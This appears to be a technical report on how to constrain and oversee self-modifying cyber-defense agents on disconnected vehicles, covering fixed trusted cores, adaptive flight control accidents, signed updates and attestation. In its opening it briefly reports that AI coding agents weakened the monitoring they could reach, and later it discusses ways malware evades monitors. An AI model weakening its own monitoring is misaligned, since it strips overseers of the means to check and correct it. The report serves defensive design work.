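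Logs belong in the core because people and monitors use them to judge the agent. The agent should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. OpenAI's coding agents weakened monitoring that they could access, and a defense agent could do the same by accident while cleaning up its files.

The core also has to hold the master copy of the rules of engagement and enforce them when the agent acts, though the agent can read them when it plans. Kott says, for instance, that an agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides, which the core could enforce by refusing to pass destructive commands to other machines. The core should also hold the recovery image, so that a bad change can't destroy the means of undoing it.

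Detectors, plans and the language model are better left outside the core, where the agent can improve them and the core can limit what they do. Moving them inside would make the core harder to verify, and the agent can't repair flaws in the core.

How well the core is protected depends on the hardware. File permissions are the weakest protection, because malware that controls the operating system can change them. Some processors have a protected mode with memory that the operating system can't write to, but code in that mode still shares a processor and power supply with the operating system. A separate processor with its own memory gives stronger protection, especially if engineers wire it directly to the brakes and a distance sensor. Read-only memory can protect the recovery image, but then only a technician can update it. A small drone may not have room for all this hardware.

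### The X-15 accident

Aircraft engineers have dealt with self-adjusting controllers since the 1950s. The control surfaces of the X-15 rocket plane had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of its flight but became powerful as it descended. One of the three aircraft therefore carried the MH-96, a control system that adjusted how strongly it corrected errors in the aircraft's motion. It did this by changing a few numbers, called gains, and not its code. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gains until the system began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a set size.

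The MH-96 was highly reliable over 65 flights, and NASA considered the aircraft superior to the other two outside the atmosphere. But on two flights it briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large signals had saturated the electronics and hidden the small oscillation that the MH-96 used to set its gain. The system therefore raised the gain too far, and the oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so the pitch corrections used all the available movement and left none to control roll.

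On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to 266,000 feet. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the trouble to a motor in a wingtip experiment. The motor began arcing about a minute after launch and disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading and, on the way down, entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.

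The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet in an upside-down dive. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, Adams still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But the MH-96 then began an oscillation that prevented it from lowering the pitch gain as the air became denser. The control surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up under forces of more than 15 g, and Adams died.

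The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 then caused the breakup. Barshi and colleagues put more of the blame on the aircraft's design and on ground control, neither of which warned him that his controls and data might be unreliable. They agree with the board that the MH-96's oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and add that engineers already knew it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident's circumstances in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, described in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*.

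Barshi and colleagues believe that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the final oscillation. Adams was supposed to do so when he switched to manual control of the small steering rockets, but the evidence suggests he forgot under an extremely heavy workload. A safeguard that depends on a busy person remembering a switch is weaker than an automatic one, and an unmanned vehicle has nobody aboard to use the switch.

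*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only fatal one in flight for a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive control system. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such systems are safe, because few crewed vehicles have had one. The 64 earlier flights without a fatal accident were also weak evidence of safety, since by the rule of three they show only that the fatal accident rate was probably below about 1 in 21 flights.

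### Limits on the F-15's neural networks

In 2006, NASA tested neural networks that adjusted the controls of a heavily modified F-15 in flight. The networks were meant to compensate for damage without being told what had failed. In one test, engineers froze the left stabilator, a movable tail surface that controls both pitch and roll. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the limits:

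- The networks ran on a separate research computer with no backup. The limits and safety monitors ran on the aircraft's flight-critical computers, which had four redundant channels.
- The networks ignored small errors. Engineers flew moderately aggressive maneuvers in a simulator and set the threshold at 120 percent of the errors they saw.
- Engineers capped the networks' weights, which determined how strongly they could alter the controls.
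- A "floating limiter" let the networks make small corrections at any speed and large ones slowly. It slowed any command that moved too far too fast, and disconnected the research system if this continued. A command beyond an outer boundary disconnected it immediately.
- The research system flew only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below the speed of sound, in maneuvers with predicted structural loads of at most 70 percent of the design limit.
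- The pilot could disengage the system in three ways.

The floating limiter is useful because it works without checking whether the network's output is correct. A defense agent could have a similar limit. The core might let the agent block five connections a minute freely, delay further blocks, and return to a fixed version of the agent if it kept trying to exceed the limit. Any attempt to block the brake controller would disconnect the agent at once. However, a real outbreak might require hundreds of blocks a minute, and the limit would then slow the agent's response.

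The engineers planned to use an onboard monitor as a safeguard to predict the loads on the aircraft's structure, but the model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. They used it on the ground instead and had to adjust its limits after comparing them with flight data. If the monitor had been on board, each adjustment would have meant new flight software and another round of tests. A disconnected vehicle has the same problem if the model in its fixed core turns out to be wrong.

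With the stabilator frozen and no adaptation, pulling back on the stick made the aircraft roll more than it pitched. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the networks generally improved the pitch response but created a tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft rocking from side to side. In a summary of the program, Bosworth attributed the oscillation tendency to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. He also reported that turbulence and sensor noise didn't harm the learning, and that only very aggressive pilot inputs had triggered the safety disengagements.

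The limits kept a disappointing controller from becoming dangerous. But the networks never went badly wrong on their own, so the flights give little evidence of how well the limiter would have contained them if they had. The flights also didn't include an adversary trying to stay just inside the limits.

### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Even a well-supervised agent will sometimes damage its host. Kott compares AICA to a robot that has to be given a chain saw, and says that nothing can guarantee it will always preserve the host's functions and data. In a 2021 article with Ligo and Linkov, he asked whether this risk could be managed. In his later chapter, he argues that users should weigh the harm the agent may do against the losses if it does nothing, and accept it if its benefits outweigh its risks, though he concedes that this answer is not fully comforting.

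The comparison can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a suspicious program is malware, r the chance that quarantining it stops the attack, L the loss if the attack succeeds, and H the harm done by the quarantine itself. The agent should act if

p × r × L > H

Suppose losing the vehicle counts as a loss of 100, quarantining a navigation program counts as a loss of 15, and a quarantine stops the attack 80 percent of the time. The agent should then quarantine the program if it estimates more than about a 19 percent chance that the program is malware. If someone instead rates the loss of the vehicle at 1,000, the threshold falls below 2 percent, and the agent should quarantine programs on very weak suspicion. Someone who reasons from the worst possible loss can therefore justify almost any action.

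Engineers can estimate H by quarantining programs on a test vehicle, and r by attacking that vehicle. Tests are much less useful for estimating L, which depends on what the adversary intends, and p, which depends on how often malware reaches real hosts. Field experience is of limited help, because nobody sees what a quarantined program would have done. Malware can also manipulate the agent's estimate of p by making a harmless program look suspicious.

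A designer or commander can set H and L before the mission, but only the agent can estimate p while the vehicle is disconnected. H and L belong in the fixed core, because an agent that can change them can make any action look worthwhile. The people who set these values may not be the ones harmed. For example, a fleet owner may value the vehicle's cargo, while a pedestrian cares more about the brakes. A decision that makes sense for one vehicle can also be a bad policy for a fleet, because one flaw in an agent shared by 1,000 vehicles can disable them all on the same day.

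Kott's comparison supports having an agent that can act, but it doesn't show that the agent should be able to change itself. Showing that would require comparing a self-modifying agent with a preloaded one. Suppose attacks would cause 100 units of damage on an undefended host, 30 with a preloaded agent and 20 with a self-modifying one. Self-modification then accounts for only 10 of the 80 units prevented, and those 10 have to exceed the extra harm from bad changes. Kott gives no figures for either the benefit or the extra harm. Engineers could begin to estimate both by running the two agents on identical test hosts, against malware neither had seen, and measuring the damage the agents caused as well as the damage they prevented.

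## Authority and updates when the link is down

A control node can catch a bad change that the fixed core has let through, but only while it has a link to the host. Losing the link has several effects:

- Nobody outside the vehicle can approve a change before the agent installs it.
- The agent learns nothing new about threats from outside. If engineers work out on Tuesday how a piece of malware spreads, a vehicle that lost contact on Monday has to manage without that knowledge.
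- The control node can't withdraw a faulty version or a stolen signing key, so the vehicle goes on trusting both.
- Nobody outside watches the agent. In the maintenance example by Kott and colleagues, an agent at the command center noticed that the vehicle was sending more diagnostic alerts than usual and asked the agents aboard for their status. It could not have done this without a link.
- The vehicle can't compare its clock with a trusted one, which weakens every safeguard that relies on an expiry date.

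*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) recommended that when a function needs a link, engineers design it around the connections it will actually have and the accuracy its decisions require. Outside review of an agent's changes needs a link, so engineers have to decide before the mission what the agent may do without that review.

### A blackout that the attacker chooses

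In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018), Kott expects the enemy to jam the vehicle's links. An enemy that can do this can choose when the agent acts alone and for how long. Malware could plant misleading data in the agent's records for weeks while the control node still rejects the resulting changes. If the enemy then jammed the link, the control node could no longer review those changes.

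Malware may be able to cut the link without a jammer. In the maintenance example, the agents respond to the attack by isolating their own subsystems from the vehicle's control buses. If malware provoked this response on the communication system, the defense could cut the link.

An agent's powers shouldn't grow when its link fails. If an agent may rewrite its code only while disconnected, anyone who can jam its radio can give it that power. It is safer for the control node to grant limited, temporary authority in advance, which applies whether or not the link is working.

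### Signed updates that are out of date

An attacker may also leave the link working and use it to send old software. A digital signature shows who approved the software, but not whether they still recommend it. The Update Framework is a specification for protecting software updates against this and similar attacks. It grew out of research that found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install software on Linux. Uptane adapts the framework to cars, trucks and other ground vehicles.

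An attacker who can answer a device's requests for updates can attack it in several ways. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers a version older than the installed one, usually to bring back a known flaw. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same old information, so the device never learns that a newer version exists. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines parts that may each carry a valid signature but don't work together, such as new software for the brake controller and old software for the computer that sends it commands.

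The Update Framework divides the authority to approve software among four roles, each with its own keys. A role can require signatures from several keys, so that stealing one isn't enough to forge the role's approval.

| Role | What it signs | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The length and hash (a digital fingerprint) of each approved file | Installation of altered or unapproved files |
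| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets lists | Mix-and-match attacks |
| Timestamp | A frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is current | Freeze attacks |

Each signed file also has a version number and an expiry date. A device looks for an update as follows:

1. It notes the time and uses this for every later expiry check, so a slow download can't fail because a file expired halfway through.
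2. It fetches every newer root file in order. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones must have signed each file, so a device that has missed several key changes can still follow them.
3. It fetches the timestamp file and rejects it if the signature is wrong, the version number has gone down or the file has expired.
4. It fetches the snapshot, checks that it matches the timestamp file, and rejects it if any version number listed there has gone down.
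5. It fetches the targets list and then the software, and checks the software's length and hash.

Uptane adds a second source of approval. One server, the image repository, holds the software and signed statements about it. Another, the director, specifies what each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main update computer accepts software only if the two agree, so an attacker has to compromise both. Weaker computers in the vehicle may check only the director's statement. Uptane warns that an attacker who has the director's targets key and access to the vehicle's internal network could install malicious software on these weaker computers. They also have no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen key.

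Neither The Update Framework nor Uptane can stop an attacker from blocking updates. The Update Framework aims only to ensure that the device can detect the blocking. Uptane also doesn't cover malware hidden inside an approved package, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't control both the main update computer and another computer in the same vehicle. That assumption may not hold for an AICA host.

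### Expiry without a trusted clock

Version numbers only prevent rollback to versions older than the installed one. *RFC 9124*, an internet standards document on firmware updates for small connected devices, describes how an attacker can exploit this limitation on a device that has been offline for a long time.

Suppose the parked vehicle goes offline on day 0 with version 5 of its software. On day 10, the manufacturer releases version 6, which has a serious flaw, and on day 15 it releases version 7 to correct it. The timestamp file for version 6 expires on day 17. The vehicle regains a link on day 30, but an attacker controls the link and sends version 6 with its original signed files. The signatures are valid, and version 6 is newer than version 5, so the version check passes. The expiry date is the only remaining defense. If a power failure has reset the vehicle's clock to day 0, day 17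 still appears in the future, and the vehicle installs the flawed version.

*RFC 9124* suggests showing a person the expiry date and asking for confirmation, but an unmanned vehicle has nobody to ask. The RFC also suggests using a trusted time server. When the vehicle regains a link, it could send the server a random number, and the server would sign that number together with the current time and send both back. An attacker couldn't substitute an old reply, because that reply would contain the wrong number.

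If the clock runs ahead instead, the vehicle treats valid updates as expired and refuses them. This can be hard to undo because computers that follow Uptane won't accept a time earlier than one they have already seen signed with the same key. An attacker who steals the time server's key could therefore send one message dated ten years ahead and block updates until the manufacturer replaces the key and the vehicle has a link to learn about the replacement.

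Uptane advises against using GPS as a secure source of time because attackers often forge the unprotected civilian signals. A clock in the fixed core with its own battery would be a better source during a blackout. Loss of power and tampering are greater dangers to such a clock than ordinary drift, since a clock that gains five seconds a day is only 15 minutes wrong after six months.

Even with a perfect clock, engineers have to choose how long a signed file stays valid. If the timestamp file expires after a week, an attacker can hide new versions for at most a week before the device notices. But the same rule would prevent a ship that is away for six months from installing updates loaded before departure once the file expired. A longer expiry period solves this but gives the attacker more time. Expiry should block only new installations, so that a long blackout doesn't shut down the software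 already running.

### Lending the agent authority to sign

In The Update Framework, the targets role can delegate the approval of certain files to another role. It can cancel the delegation by signing a new list that omits it. This could give the updater in the agent's fixed core a limited right to approve changes. For example, the updater's key might be valid for detection rules and response plans, but not for the checker or the updater itself.

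The arrangement would break the framework's rule that keys a computer uses automatically must not belong to any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install. The updater on a disconnected vehicle has to sign automatically. Engineers could make the key harder to misuse by requiring signatures from two separate computers on the vehicle, so malware would have to control both. Uptane allows delegations in which several roles must sign the same software.

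Expiry matters more for this key than for most others, because the control node can't cancel the delegation while the vehicle is out of contact. For a two-week mission, the key might be valid for 16 days. After that, the agent could still use its existing rules but not approve new ones. Expiry again depends on the clock, and malware that can stop the clock can keep the key valid indefinitely.

### Waiting for instructions

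The simplest policy for an isolated agent is to make no changes. Earlier test results then remain valid, and the control node has no changes to review afterwards. This does little harm if the blackout lasts an hour, but over several weeks, malware can keep using any flaw it finds.

Spacecraft follow a similar policy when something goes wrong. According to *Fault Protection* (1995), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the main purpose of autonomous fault protection is to put the craft in a safe state in which it can receive commands. The exception is during critical events, such as the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit, when stopping could lose the mission.

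JPL's *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again* (2009) describes a typical case, in which the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode on August 26, 2009, for the fourth time that year. It maintained communications and limited its activities until ground controllers sent further instructions. JPL's *Spacecraft Out of Safe Mode* (2009) reports that controllers didn't bring it out of safe mode until December 8, more than three months later.

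The orbiter lost months of scientific work, but waiting was still reasonable because it could communicate with the people diagnosing the fault, and nobody was attacking it. A vehicle that waits under attack gives the malware more time, and the attacker may be blocking the instructions the vehicle is waiting for. The exception for critical events would also apply to much of a military mission.

Attackers can exploit safe mode too. SPARTA, a catalog of attacks on spacecraft and countermeasures (unrelated to the firm that tested ClearView), recommends preventing attackers from turning fault management against the craft. Its examples include a safe mode that bypasses encryption and a nearby maneuver that triggers safe mode. A vehicle's safe mode should therefore require the same signatures as its normal mode, even if this makes recovery harder for a technician.

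### Allowing some changes

A less strict policy lets the agent choose among changes that engineers have approved in advance. Engineers are unlikely to test every combination of these changes, but they could test 20 combinations and sign a statement for each, as the snapshot role does. The agent would then be limited to those 20, so it couldn't create its own mix-and-match problem. However, malware can still try to provoke a switch to the configuration that inspects the least traffic, and the 20 may not include one that suits an attack the engineers didn't foresee.

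Another policy limits the number of changes the agent may write itself. The count has to survive restarts and rollbacks, so the fixed core should keep it. Malware could launch minor attacks to use up the allowed changes before the main attack. Reserving a few changes for emergencies would help, but the agent can't be sure which attack is the main one.

Under a third policy, the agent may make temporary changes that lapse unless the control node confirms them. A bad exemption for tire reports would then disappear after, say, six hours, but so would a good repair. If the agent patches its log reader and an attacker jams the link, the flawed version returns six hours later and the malware can exploit it. The agent could renew a change by rerunning its tests, but tests that missed a fault the first time may miss it again.

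The rules for renewing a change should therefore depend on what the change does. New permissions and exemptions from inspection should lapse unless confirmed from outside, because they help the malware. The agent might itself renew a repair to its own code if that code still passes its tests. Changes that depend on each other have to lapse together, since removing a new log format while keeping the detector that reads it would break the detector.

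These policies can be combined. For example, an agent could use approved configurations by default and have a small budget of temporary changes for attacks that none of the configurations handles.

### How unreviewed changes add up

Suppose an agent makes two changes an hour during a 36-hour blackout. By the end, it has made 72 changes that nobody outside has reviewed. If each has a 1 percent chance of carrying a harmful fault that the agent's checks miss, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one change is harmful is

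1 − 0.99^72 ≈ 51.5%

With a budget of ten changes, it is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

The next table compares the policies under the same assumptions.

| Policy | Unreviewed changes made | In force after 36 hours | Chance that one in force is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, or approved ones only | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| No limit | 72 | 72 | 51.5% |
| Budget of ten | 10 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Changes that lapse after six hours | 72 | 12 | 11.4% |

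The last two policies leave similar risks at the end, but the agent whose changes lapse still makes 72 changes. The chance that at least one harmful change takes effect remains 51.5 percent, and six hours is long enough for one to delete a program or stop a motor.

A budget also stops the attacker from raising the risk by prolonging the blackout. If the jamming lasts a week, an agent with no limit makes 336 changes, and the chance of at least one harmful fault rises to about 97 percent. With a budget of ten changes, the chance stays at 9.6 percent.

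These results depend heavily on the assumed 1 percent rate. If 5 percent of changes are harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change is about 97.5 percent over 72 changes and about 40 percent over ten. By the rule of three, people would have to review about 300 earlier changes of the same kind, and find none harmful, to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

The budget also has to limit the size of each change, because an agent could otherwise pack 72 edits into ten large changes, and the risk would be the same as before. A limit on the number of lines per change, or on which modules the agent may touch, would prevent this.

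Real faults are correlated, because the same model writes every change and may repeat a mistake that the same tests miss each time. In the extreme case, either all 72 changes are faulty or none is. The chance of any fault is then 1 percent, compared with 51.5 percent if faults were independent, but when a fault does occur, it affects everything the agent has written. The average number of faulty changes per blackout is 0.72 in both cases.

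Other connections between faults make the total risk higher. If an early change damages the log reader, the agent bases later changes on bad data, and their fault rate may rise well above 1 percent. Poisoned data can have the same effect. Two changes that are harmless separately can also do harm together. Seventy-two changes form 2,556 pairs, while ten form 45. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful interaction, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is about 23 percent with 72 changes and less than half a percent with ten. A budget therefore reduces the risk from interactions proportionally more than the risk from single faults.

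### Agents that have grown apart

When the link returns, vehicles that left with identical agents may have different ones. Suppose two vehicles started with a scan detector that raises an alarm at 100 probes an hour. The first vehicle's agent lowered the threshold to 10 after meeting malware that made only 15 probes an hour. The second's raised it to 150 because a maintenance laptop legitimately made 120. Averaging the two thresholds gives 80, which misses the malware and flags the laptop. A threshold of 10 with an exception for that laptop would handle both, but engineers can only find this solution if each agent recorded why it made its change.

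Programmers deal with a similar problem when several people edit the same code. In a three-way merge, they compare both new versions with the version they came from. They keep any change that only one side made, but somebody has to decide when both sides changed the same item differently. This catches the conflict between the two thresholds but can miss conflicts between changes to different items. Suppose one agent starts recording times in milliseconds, and the other adds a detector that expects seconds. The changes are in different files and merge without warning, but the combined detector misjudges every interval by a factor of 1,000. The control node therefore has to test the merged version as a new program, even if it has already tested each set of changes separately.

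Version numbers can also conflict if the agent numbers its own changes in the same series as official releases. An agent that leaves with version 5 and makes 72 changes returns with version 77. When the control node then offers version 6, the vehicle rejects it as a rollback attack. The Update Framework describes how an attacker can cause the same problem with a fast-forward attack, raising version numbers so far that the device mistakes real updates for old ones. The agent should count its changes separately, for example as "version 5, local change 72", so that official version 6 counts as newer.

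### A procedure for reconnection

The link may last only a few minutes, so the most urgent exchanges should come first. One workable order is:

1. The agent stops making changes, so that the control node can review a version that stays the same.
2. The vehicle gets a signed statement of the time, then the newest root keys and the list of withdrawn versions. These files are small, and every later step depends on them.
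3. The vehicle sends a signed report of what it is running. Uptane already requires such a report, with the installed software, any attack detected and a counter that reveals an old copy. The agent would add each change, the evidence for it and the actions it took as a result.
4. The control node suspends any new permission or exemption until someone has reviewed it, unless suspending it would put the vehicle in immediate danger.
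5. Reviewers examine the remaining changes, starting with those in force that could do the most harm.
6. Engineers merge the changes worth sharing, test the result and release it under a new official number.

The control node also needs proof that the report is true, because malware may have written it.

The review can take much longer than the blackout. If 20 vehicles return with 72 changes each, reviewers have 1,440 to examine. At 15 minutes each, this takes 360 hours, or nine working weeks for one person. Limiting each vehicle to ten changes would reduce this to 50 hours. Without a limit, reviewers may start approving changes they have barely read.

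Reviewers can save time by comparing each vehicle's current version with the one it left with. A threshold that changed 30 times then counts as one difference. But this comparison hides changes the agent made and later reversed, and one of these may have deleted a program or let malware reach another computer. Reviewers also need to check the log for irreversible actions, including any the agent took under a change that has since lapsed.

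The control node could avoid merging by returning every vehicle to the official version and keeping the agents' changes only as evidence for engineers. This is the safest choice for a vehicle that has returned to base. A vehicle still under attack may depend on one of its own changes, and removing that change could let the malware back in. It could keep its own version for a while, under closer observation.

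Some changes never need merging. An exception for one vehicle's laptop can stay on that vehicle, whereas a detector for new malware may help the whole fleet. Sharing also carries the greatest risk, because a poisoned change could spread from one vehicle to all of them. Before releasing a shared change, engineers should test it on traffic from vehicles that were not part of the same attack. The exemption for tire reports looks sensible on the infected vehicle, where thousands of odd reports caused false alarms. It solves no problem on the other vehicles, which saw no such reports, so a reviewer should ask where the reports came from.

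## Telling a changed agent from a compromised one

While the link is down, an agent must decide without a reviewer's help whether a peer that behaves oddly has adapted or been compromised by malware. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent making this decision in seconds. Kott and colleagues reprinted the scenario as an appendix to the AICA report.

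An agent called Blue-17 detects malware on its device and asks its control node for instructions. No answer comes, so at 3 seconds it asks two peers, Blue-19 and Blue-23. At 10 seconds it stops waiting and then isolates the malware on its own. Blue-23's answer arrives at 23 seconds with an invalid digital signature. By 28 seconds, Blue-17 has neutralized Blue-23. It then installs a copy of itself on Blue-23's device. The times are illustrative.

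De Lucia and colleagues write that Blue-23 may be compromised and, one step later, that Blue-17 has discovered the compromise, but they describe no test in between. An invalid signature shows only that the message doesn't match the key Blue-17 expected. Interference may have damaged the message, the enemy may have forged it, or Blue-23 may have repaired the code that formats its messages and introduced a small error. But malware that controlled Blue-23 and could use its key would have sent a valid signature.

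If Blue-23 had merely adapted, Blue-17 would have destroyed a healthy defender. The replacement starts from Blue-17's initial state, so it would lack anything Blue-23 had learned, including any repair that was keeping malware out. An enemy could also forge one message to make friendly agents overwrite each other. The scenario also breaks AICA's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides.

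### How a device proves what it is running

Blue-17 could have asked Blue-23 for better evidence. In remote attestation, a device proves to another party, the verifier, what software it is running:

1. The verifier sends a challenge containing a new random number, so that the device can't reuse an old answer.
2. A protected component on the device, which the rest of the software can't alter, computes a hash of the software.
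3. The component signs the hash and the random number with a key that only it can read, and the device sends the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of known-good hashes.

Checking measurements of software works well when the software rarely changes and the network is reliable. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes servers that repeatedly report such measurements to a verifier. The verifier detected a violation in under a second, and the system cut the server off from the others in about three seconds.

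Legitimate self-modification breaks the last step. If an agent lowers its scan threshold from 100 to 10, a hash that covers the threshold changes completely, just as it would if malware had replaced the whole agent. The check shows only that the hash isn't on the verifier's list. Engineers could leave the agent's rules and thresholds out of the measurement, but then the verifier would miss a rule exempting tire reports from inspection.

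Ordinary updates can already make a machine look compromised when it isn't. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail attestation by the open-source system Keylime. Generating the list of acceptable measurements automatically reduces such failures, but the method still depends on continuous online monitoring. A software maker can publish the hash of an official update in advance, but nobody outside the vehicle can do this for a patch that the agent wrote an hour ago.

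### A thousand peers

Suppose an agent checks 1,000 peers, of which 10 are compromised. Of the 990 healthy ones, 396 (40 percent) have changed their own code. If every compromise alters the hash, the check flags all 10 compromised agents and the 396 changed ones. Only about 2.5 percent of the 406 flagged agents are compromised, which is below the roughly 19 percent certainty the agent needed before acting in the earlier quarantine example.

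An agent that followed Blue-17's example would overwrite 396 healthy peers to remove 10 compromised ones. Two healthy agents that had both changed would flag each other, and whichever acted first would overwrite the other.

A second check that recognizes legitimate changes would help, but it has to recognize nearly all of them. The next table assumes that this check never clears a compromised agent.

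| Legitimate changes recognized | Healthy agents still flagged | Share of flagged agents that are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 396 | 2.5% |
| 90% | About 40 | About 20% |
| 99% | About 4 | About 71% |

Assuming that every compromise alters the hash is optimistic. Malware may work only through data the measurement doesn't cover, or it may have corrupted the agent so that it makes a harmful change through the approved procedure. If 4 of the 10 compromised agents keep a known-good hash, the check flags 402 agents, of which 6 (1.5 percent) are compromised, and clears the other 4 compromised agents along with 594 healthy ones.

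### Vouching for a property

A verifier can accept code it doesn't recognize if a component it trusts has checked that code. In property-based attestation, the device proves that its software meets a stated requirement, whatever the software's hash. The fixed core could sign a statement such as "the agent now running passed checker version 4, and every quarantine goes through the rules of engagement."

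The core doesn't change during a mission, so a hash check still works for it. Ordinary computers establish trust in stages. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the firmware measures the boot loader, which measures the kernel. On the vehicle, the hardware would measure the core, and the core would attest to the agent. Peers would need only the core's hash, not the hashes of 396 altered agents.

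The core has to run its checker once per change, which may take seconds or hours. It can then answer later challenges by measuring the program to confirm that it is still the approved one. Without this measurement, malware could replace the program and keep the approval. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation (2020)* makes a similar point about proofs that a program ran correctly. Unless the device also attests the program, such a proof means only that "some code executed successfully."

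The core can vouch only for what its checker can test, which doesn't include whether a new detector will catch unfamiliar malware.

### A signed history of changes

The core could also keep a record that lets a peer reconstruct how the agent reached its current version. Each entry would contain the hashes of the old and new versions, the time, the reason for the change and the checker's verdict. It would also contain a hash of the entry before it:

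Eₙ = hash(Eₙ₋₁, old version, new version, time, reason, verdict)

Altering an early entry would change every later Eₙ, so the core's signature on the newest one protects the whole chain. Blue-17 could start from the official version it knows, follow Blue-23's entries and confirm that they end at the hash of the code Blue-23 is running. At 500 bytes per entry, a history of 72 changes takes 36 kilobytes, excluding the code itself.

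Malware might present an old copy of the chain to hide recent changes. The core exposes this if it keeps a counter that never goes backwards and signs the counter's value together with the verifier's random number. The history still doesn't show that a change was wise. A poisoned exemption for tire reports would have a valid entry if it went through the approved procedure.

Companies have built something similar for connected servers. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a tamper-resistant ledger that records attestation policies and keys over time. If the service that registers keys is later found to be compromised, auditors can use the ledger to find the attestation records that depended on it. A disconnected vehicle would have to keep its own chain of records and upload it when it returns.

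Keeping identity, keys and requests consistent during a software update remains an open problem even for cloud services with good connections. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) uses a fixed software image to give a hosted language model a definite identity, and leaves this problem to future work.

### Attesting what a program does

A program with a known-good hash can still misbehave if an attacker exploits a flaw while it runs. A Trusted Platform Module, the security chip that Kott and colleagues suggest for AICA, wouldn't reveal this, because it measures software only when the computer starts. They conclude that AICA needs new ways to check each component during operation.

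*C-FLAT* (2016) attests the path that a program takes through its code. At every branch, added code passes the start and destination to a protected part of the processor, which adds them to a running hash and counts how often each loop repeats. The verifier compares the result with those of permitted paths. In tests on a medical syringe pump, this exposed an attack that made the pump dispense fluid without a request, and another that changed the dose, which was detected because the pump's motor loop ran an unexpected number of times.

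Attestation added 1.2 to 4.8 seconds to an hour of pumping, or 0.03 to 0.13 percent. On a temperature controller, it added 237 microseconds to each control cycle. This is negligible for a controller that runs once a second, but it would take up almost a quarter of each cycle in a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second.

The method suits a self-modifying agent badly because each new version has different permitted paths, so the verifier needs a new description of them. *C-FLAT* also can't directly detect some attacks on programs that legitimately make their own code writable. An attacker can corrupt the data such a program uses to rewrite itself, and the program then installs malicious code while following a permitted path. *DIALED* (2021) covers data as well as paths, but it is secure only if the verifier can detect any modification of the monitored code. Both methods would work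 better on small programs that stay fixed, such as the rules-of-engagement check.

### Measurements stored during a blackout

All these methods so far answer a challenge, and during a blackout nobody may send one. Malware could infect an agent on Monday, delete itself on Wednesday and leave nothing for a verifier to find on Friday. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, had the device measure itself on a schedule and store the results for later collection. The measurement at time t is

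Mₜ = ⟨t, H(memₜ), MAC_K(t, H(memₜ))⟩

where H(memₜ) is a hash of the device's memory, and the last term is a code that only someone with the secret key K can compute. The protected component has this key and malware doesn't. The device can therefore keep the measurements in ordinary memory. Malware can delete or damage them, but it can't forge replacements, and the verifier treats a gap as a sign of infection.

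Collection is fast because the device has already computed the measurements. On a 1 GHz board with 10 megabytes of memory to measure, sending stored results took 0.015 milliseconds, while measuring on demand took 285.6 milliseconds. Each measurement still takes just as long to compute. On an 8 MHz device, measuring 10 kilobytes took seven seconds, which is too long to interrupt a brake controller. If the device is allowed to abandon a measurement in an emergency, malware can use that exception to abandon every measurement.

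The device overwrites its oldest results when storage runs out, so n slots cover a blackout of at most n times the interval between measurements. A 36-hour blackout with hourly measurements needs 36 slots. The clock has to be tamper-proof, because malware could otherwise turn the clock back and replace a measurement that showed its presence.

Malware that enters and leaves between measurements escapes detection. If it arrives at a random time and stays for 15 minutes, hourly measurements miss it 75 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the schedule can time the malware to avoid every measurement, so Carpent and colleagues suggest measuring at irregular intervals derived from the secret key.

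Stored measurements are more useful for a self-modifying agent when combined with a signed history. Suppose the history shows that the agent moved from version A to version B at 3:10. A measurement of B at 4:00 is then consistent with a legitimate change. A measurement of B at 3:00, or of an unrecorded version C at any time, means that something bypassed the approved procedure. Both records are needed to distinguish these cases, because the measurements show only what was running and the history shows only what the core approved.

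### Checking peers over unreliable links

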